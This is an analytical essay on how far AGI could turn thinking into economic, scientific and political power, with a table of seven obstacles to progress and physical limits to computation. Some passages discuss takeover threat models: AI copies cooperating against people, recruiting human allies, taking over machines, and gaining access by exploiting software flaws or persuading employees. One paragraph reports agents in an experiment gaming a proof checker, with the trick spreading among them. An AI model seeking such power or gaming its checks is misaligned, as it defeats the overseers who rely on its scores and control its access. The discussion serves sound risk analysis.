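If thinking is the main limit in some fields but not in others, AI should have its biggest successes where a result needs little except thinking and a computer can check it. Genewein and colleagues list some of the year's main results, and most fit this pattern. AI systems proved that solutions to one form of the Navier–Stokes equations can become infinite in a finite time. They wrote hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer had checked. AI also wrote a proof, in the language of the proof checker Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. In programming, AI rewrote Bun, a software tool of 500,000 lines, in a different language in under two weeks. It also found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that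 would let a user take over the machine, and drafted repairs.

These examples are strong evidence that skilled thinking was the main obstacle in at least some fields. Mathematicians, for instance, needed proofs rather than equipment. The examples are much weaker evidence about power. A repair to Linux protects nobody until its maintainers accept it and users install it, and either step can take longer than writing the repair. The list's one medical example is a system that proposes new uses for existing drugs, and someone still has to test those proposals on cells, animals and patients.

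AI research falls in between. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and already substantially speeding up the company's work on its next models. He thought AI might be only one or two years from building the next generation by itself. But that work also includes deciding what to try and waiting for training runs to finish. If writing code took 40% of a laboratory's time and AI made it instant, the laboratory would be about 1.7 times as fast. Genewein's team note that digital researchers would still have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results, and that making better chips requires factories.

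More thinking can help even there. For example, a laboratory that chooses better experiments needs to run fewer of them. The speed at which models improve will be a better measure of how much it helps than the share of code that AI writes.

### A horsepower explosion

Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, former AI forecasters who founded a company to automate all work, think even the phrase "intelligence explosion" is misleading. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away*, Besiroglu said it was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines were important, but so were changes in farming, transport, law and finance, and the move from the countryside into cities. A steam engine would have been of little use without coal, railways and people to buy the cloth.

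Erdil expected that in about 2045 AI would become able to do everything a remote worker can, and Besiroglu expected this somewhat sooner. They reasoned that AI had gained one major ability, such as playing complex games or using language well, for roughly every thousandfold increase in the computing power used for training. They thought this computing power could grow perhaps another thousandfold or ten-thousandfold before AI took up a sizeable share of the world economy. That would allow one more such ability, or maybe two, but AI might need several to do a remote worker's job, including acting independently and keeping to a plan for months.

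Part of this forecast now looks weaker. Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if an AI could finish an unfamiliar computer game that it had no guides to. By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar interactive puzzles with software that preserved its reasoning, though these are much shorter than most commercial games. The argument about jobs has held up better. Erdil pointed out that people often think of a job as one task, such as booking flights, that takes up only a small part of the working day. By Amdahl's law, automating that task speeds up the whole job only slightly.

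Both men still expect the economy to double every year once AI can do nearly everything. They disagree with Amodei and Karnofsky mainly about how long this will take and how much else has to change first.

### Outdoing large organisations

Karnofsky compares the number of AI copies with the number of people who work for Google, but Google also has data centres, patents, contracts, billions of users and a well-known brand. A million brilliant newcomers with none of these could not simply take its place. Nor could they simply replace a hospital without its licence to treat patients, or a central bank without its legal right to issue money.

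Narayanan and Kapoor describe three stages by which a technology comes to have an effect. Invention produces a method, innovation turns it into useful products, and diffusion happens as people adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. In a World Bank presentation, Narayanan gives the example of language models, which led to AI code editors, which let individuals create simple apps. Each stage moves at its own pace. Narayanan and Kapoor say that where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do.

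Electricity is the classic case. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but at first most owners replaced the big steam engine with a big electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out their factories to suit the work.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a gradual start doesn't make AI just another technology. AI's effects may arrive slowly at first and then speed up. AI could spread faster than electric motors did because nobody has to manufacture and deliver each copy, and an AGI could help redesign the work it is replacing. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start, just as new factories could be laid out for electricity without tearing out old shafts.

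An AI company would probably outdo an established one soonest in software, translation, financial analysis and mathematics, where customers can judge the product quickly and making it requires little besides computers. Outdoing a railway or a hospital would take much longer, because the company would have to buy one, build one or persuade one to cooperate. Money can overcome many of these obstacles, which is why the economic argument matters so much.

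### Money, knowledge and authority

Doing valuable work doesn't always make the worker rich. Genewein and colleagues expect the work that today's AI can do to become a commodity, sold cheaply by many interchangeable suppliers. Arithmetic already is one. A pocket calculator can multiply faster than any person, but nobody has gained much power by owning one. If AGI became equally cheap, most of the benefit might go to its users and to the owners of whatever was still scarce, such as chips, electricity, land or private data. But if only one company could run an AGI, that company could charge almost as much as the people the AGI replaced, or keep it for its own research and trading.

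Scientific power probably follows most directly from these advantages. Someone who can design a new material or find flaws in other people's software can do things that others can't. How long this lead lasts depends on how quickly rivals catch up and whether the discoverer can turn the result into something that works.

Political power depends much more on other people. A government has power because officials, soldiers and citizens mostly obey it. Having a better plan for the health service doesn't give an AI the right to carry it out. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticizes writers who treat AGI as a universal solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

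Karnofsky and Amodei are more worried about force and influence than about authority. Both answer the objection that an AI has no body. Amodei says that it could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, or speed up the development of robots, and that people already act for others they have never met. Karnofsky adds that AI systems could recruit human allies or earn money. These replies show that a body isn't strictly necessary, but not how easily an AI could get enough people or robots to do what it wanted while others tried to stop it.

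People might also keep a balance of power by having many companies and governments run their own AI systems. Karnofsky answers that this won't help if the AI systems cooperate with one another against people. Such cooperation is far from certain. In the experiments on AI teams, agents running on the same model often failed to coordinate even over a shared computing budget, and they had no opponents. But those failures often shrank when the researchers improved the organisation, and future systems may coordinate much better. Karnofsky's argument also assumes that the copies want to overthrow humanity, in order to ask what would happen if they did, so it isn't evidence of how likely they are to want this.

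Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that capability alone isn't enough for such a catastrophe. An AI acting on its own would also need freedom to act, access to important systems and the ability to keep going, and the safeguards against it would have to be weak. People decide much of this when they choose what to connect an AI to. An AGI with no access to a bank's systems can't steal from it unless it first gets in by finding a flaw in the software or persuading an employee. Being better at these things would make it more powerful by helping it gain access, so capability and access aren't completely separate.

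### Seven ways progress could slow

Even if an AGI could not outdo large organisations, it might help to build a superintelligence that could. Genewein and colleagues examine seven things that could slow or stop this, and what might counter each of them.

| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good training text runs out | Simulations, and data that AI systems produce themselves |
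| Resources | Money, chips or energy can't keep growing fast enough | Income from AI, and more efficient methods |
| Neural networks | Today's methods turn out not to be enough for AGI | New methods, perhaps found with the help of AI |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction | AI can't form truly new concepts | Large groups of AI systems, or learning directly from the world |
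| Evaluation | Nobody can measure superhuman ability quickly and reliably | Tests that AI helps to create and run |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, public opposition or regulation hold AI back | Competition between companies and countries |

Nobody knows yet which of these will matter most, as the case of harder research shows. Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up the growth in chip performance takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Training that many people took decades. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months, at the same cost. But the extra researchers would help only with the thinking, and wouldn't provide the money for a more expensive factory if each new chip also needs one.

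The abstraction barrier is more speculative. Models learn mostly from human writing, so they inherit concepts such as force and cause that people took centuries to develop. Genewein's team imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but with only pre-Newtonian science. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity. No one has run this experiment, and few people from before Newton's time could have reached general relativity either. Still, if AI can't form new concepts without observing the world and testing its ideas, the pace of experiments will limit scientific progress, however fast the AI thinks. Large groups of AI systems might nevertheless achieve far more than any one of them.

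Evaluating AI is already difficult in practice. In an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread to others. Some agents objected, tried to alert the conference organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no way to punish the cheats. Copies of an AI that share everything they learn will also share ways to cheat. An AI that is very good at getting high scores may therefore achieve less than its scores suggest.

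### Neither omniscient nor omnipotent

Genewein and colleagues say that even a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because it would face limits that no amount of research could remove.

An AI with these advantages couldn't know everything, because it would have to learn about the world through measurements, which are never complete or perfectly precise. This is true even of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter, one of the report's authors, devised as the upper limit of machine intelligence. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones a higher starting probability, and updates these probabilities with each observation. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No agent can do better on average over all these environments, but AIXI still has to observe the world to find out which one it is in. No real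 computer could run it.

Logic also limits what an AI could do. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. A superintelligence could do this for a great many programs, but not for all of them.

A human-level AI also couldn't do everything. No signal can travel faster than light. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter may be impossible to make. Faster thinking doesn't speed up an organism or an economy, so if nobody can simulate one precisely enough, the AI would have to wait to see how it behaves.

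Computation requires a minimum amount of energy. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 700 watts and does roughly 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so each operation takes about 3.5 × 10^−13 joules. If an operation erases 1,000 bits, the chip uses about 100,000 times the minimum, so chips could become far more efficient before reaching this limit.

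Other theoretical limits may also make little practical difference. Suppose a delivery driver has to visit 20 towns and return home by the shortest route. There are about 6 × 10^16 possible routes, and each extra town multiplies that number, so checking every route soon becomes impossible for any computer. But ordinary software finds excellent routes through thousands of towns without checking every route.

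For this reason, we can infer little from the known limits about whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate. Genewein's team think that for many problems, the only way to know how good an approximate solution can get may be to find one and try it. A superintelligence could never play provably perfect chess, since that would require searching more positions than any computer could examine, but it could still beat everyone on Earth, as a program on a phone already can.
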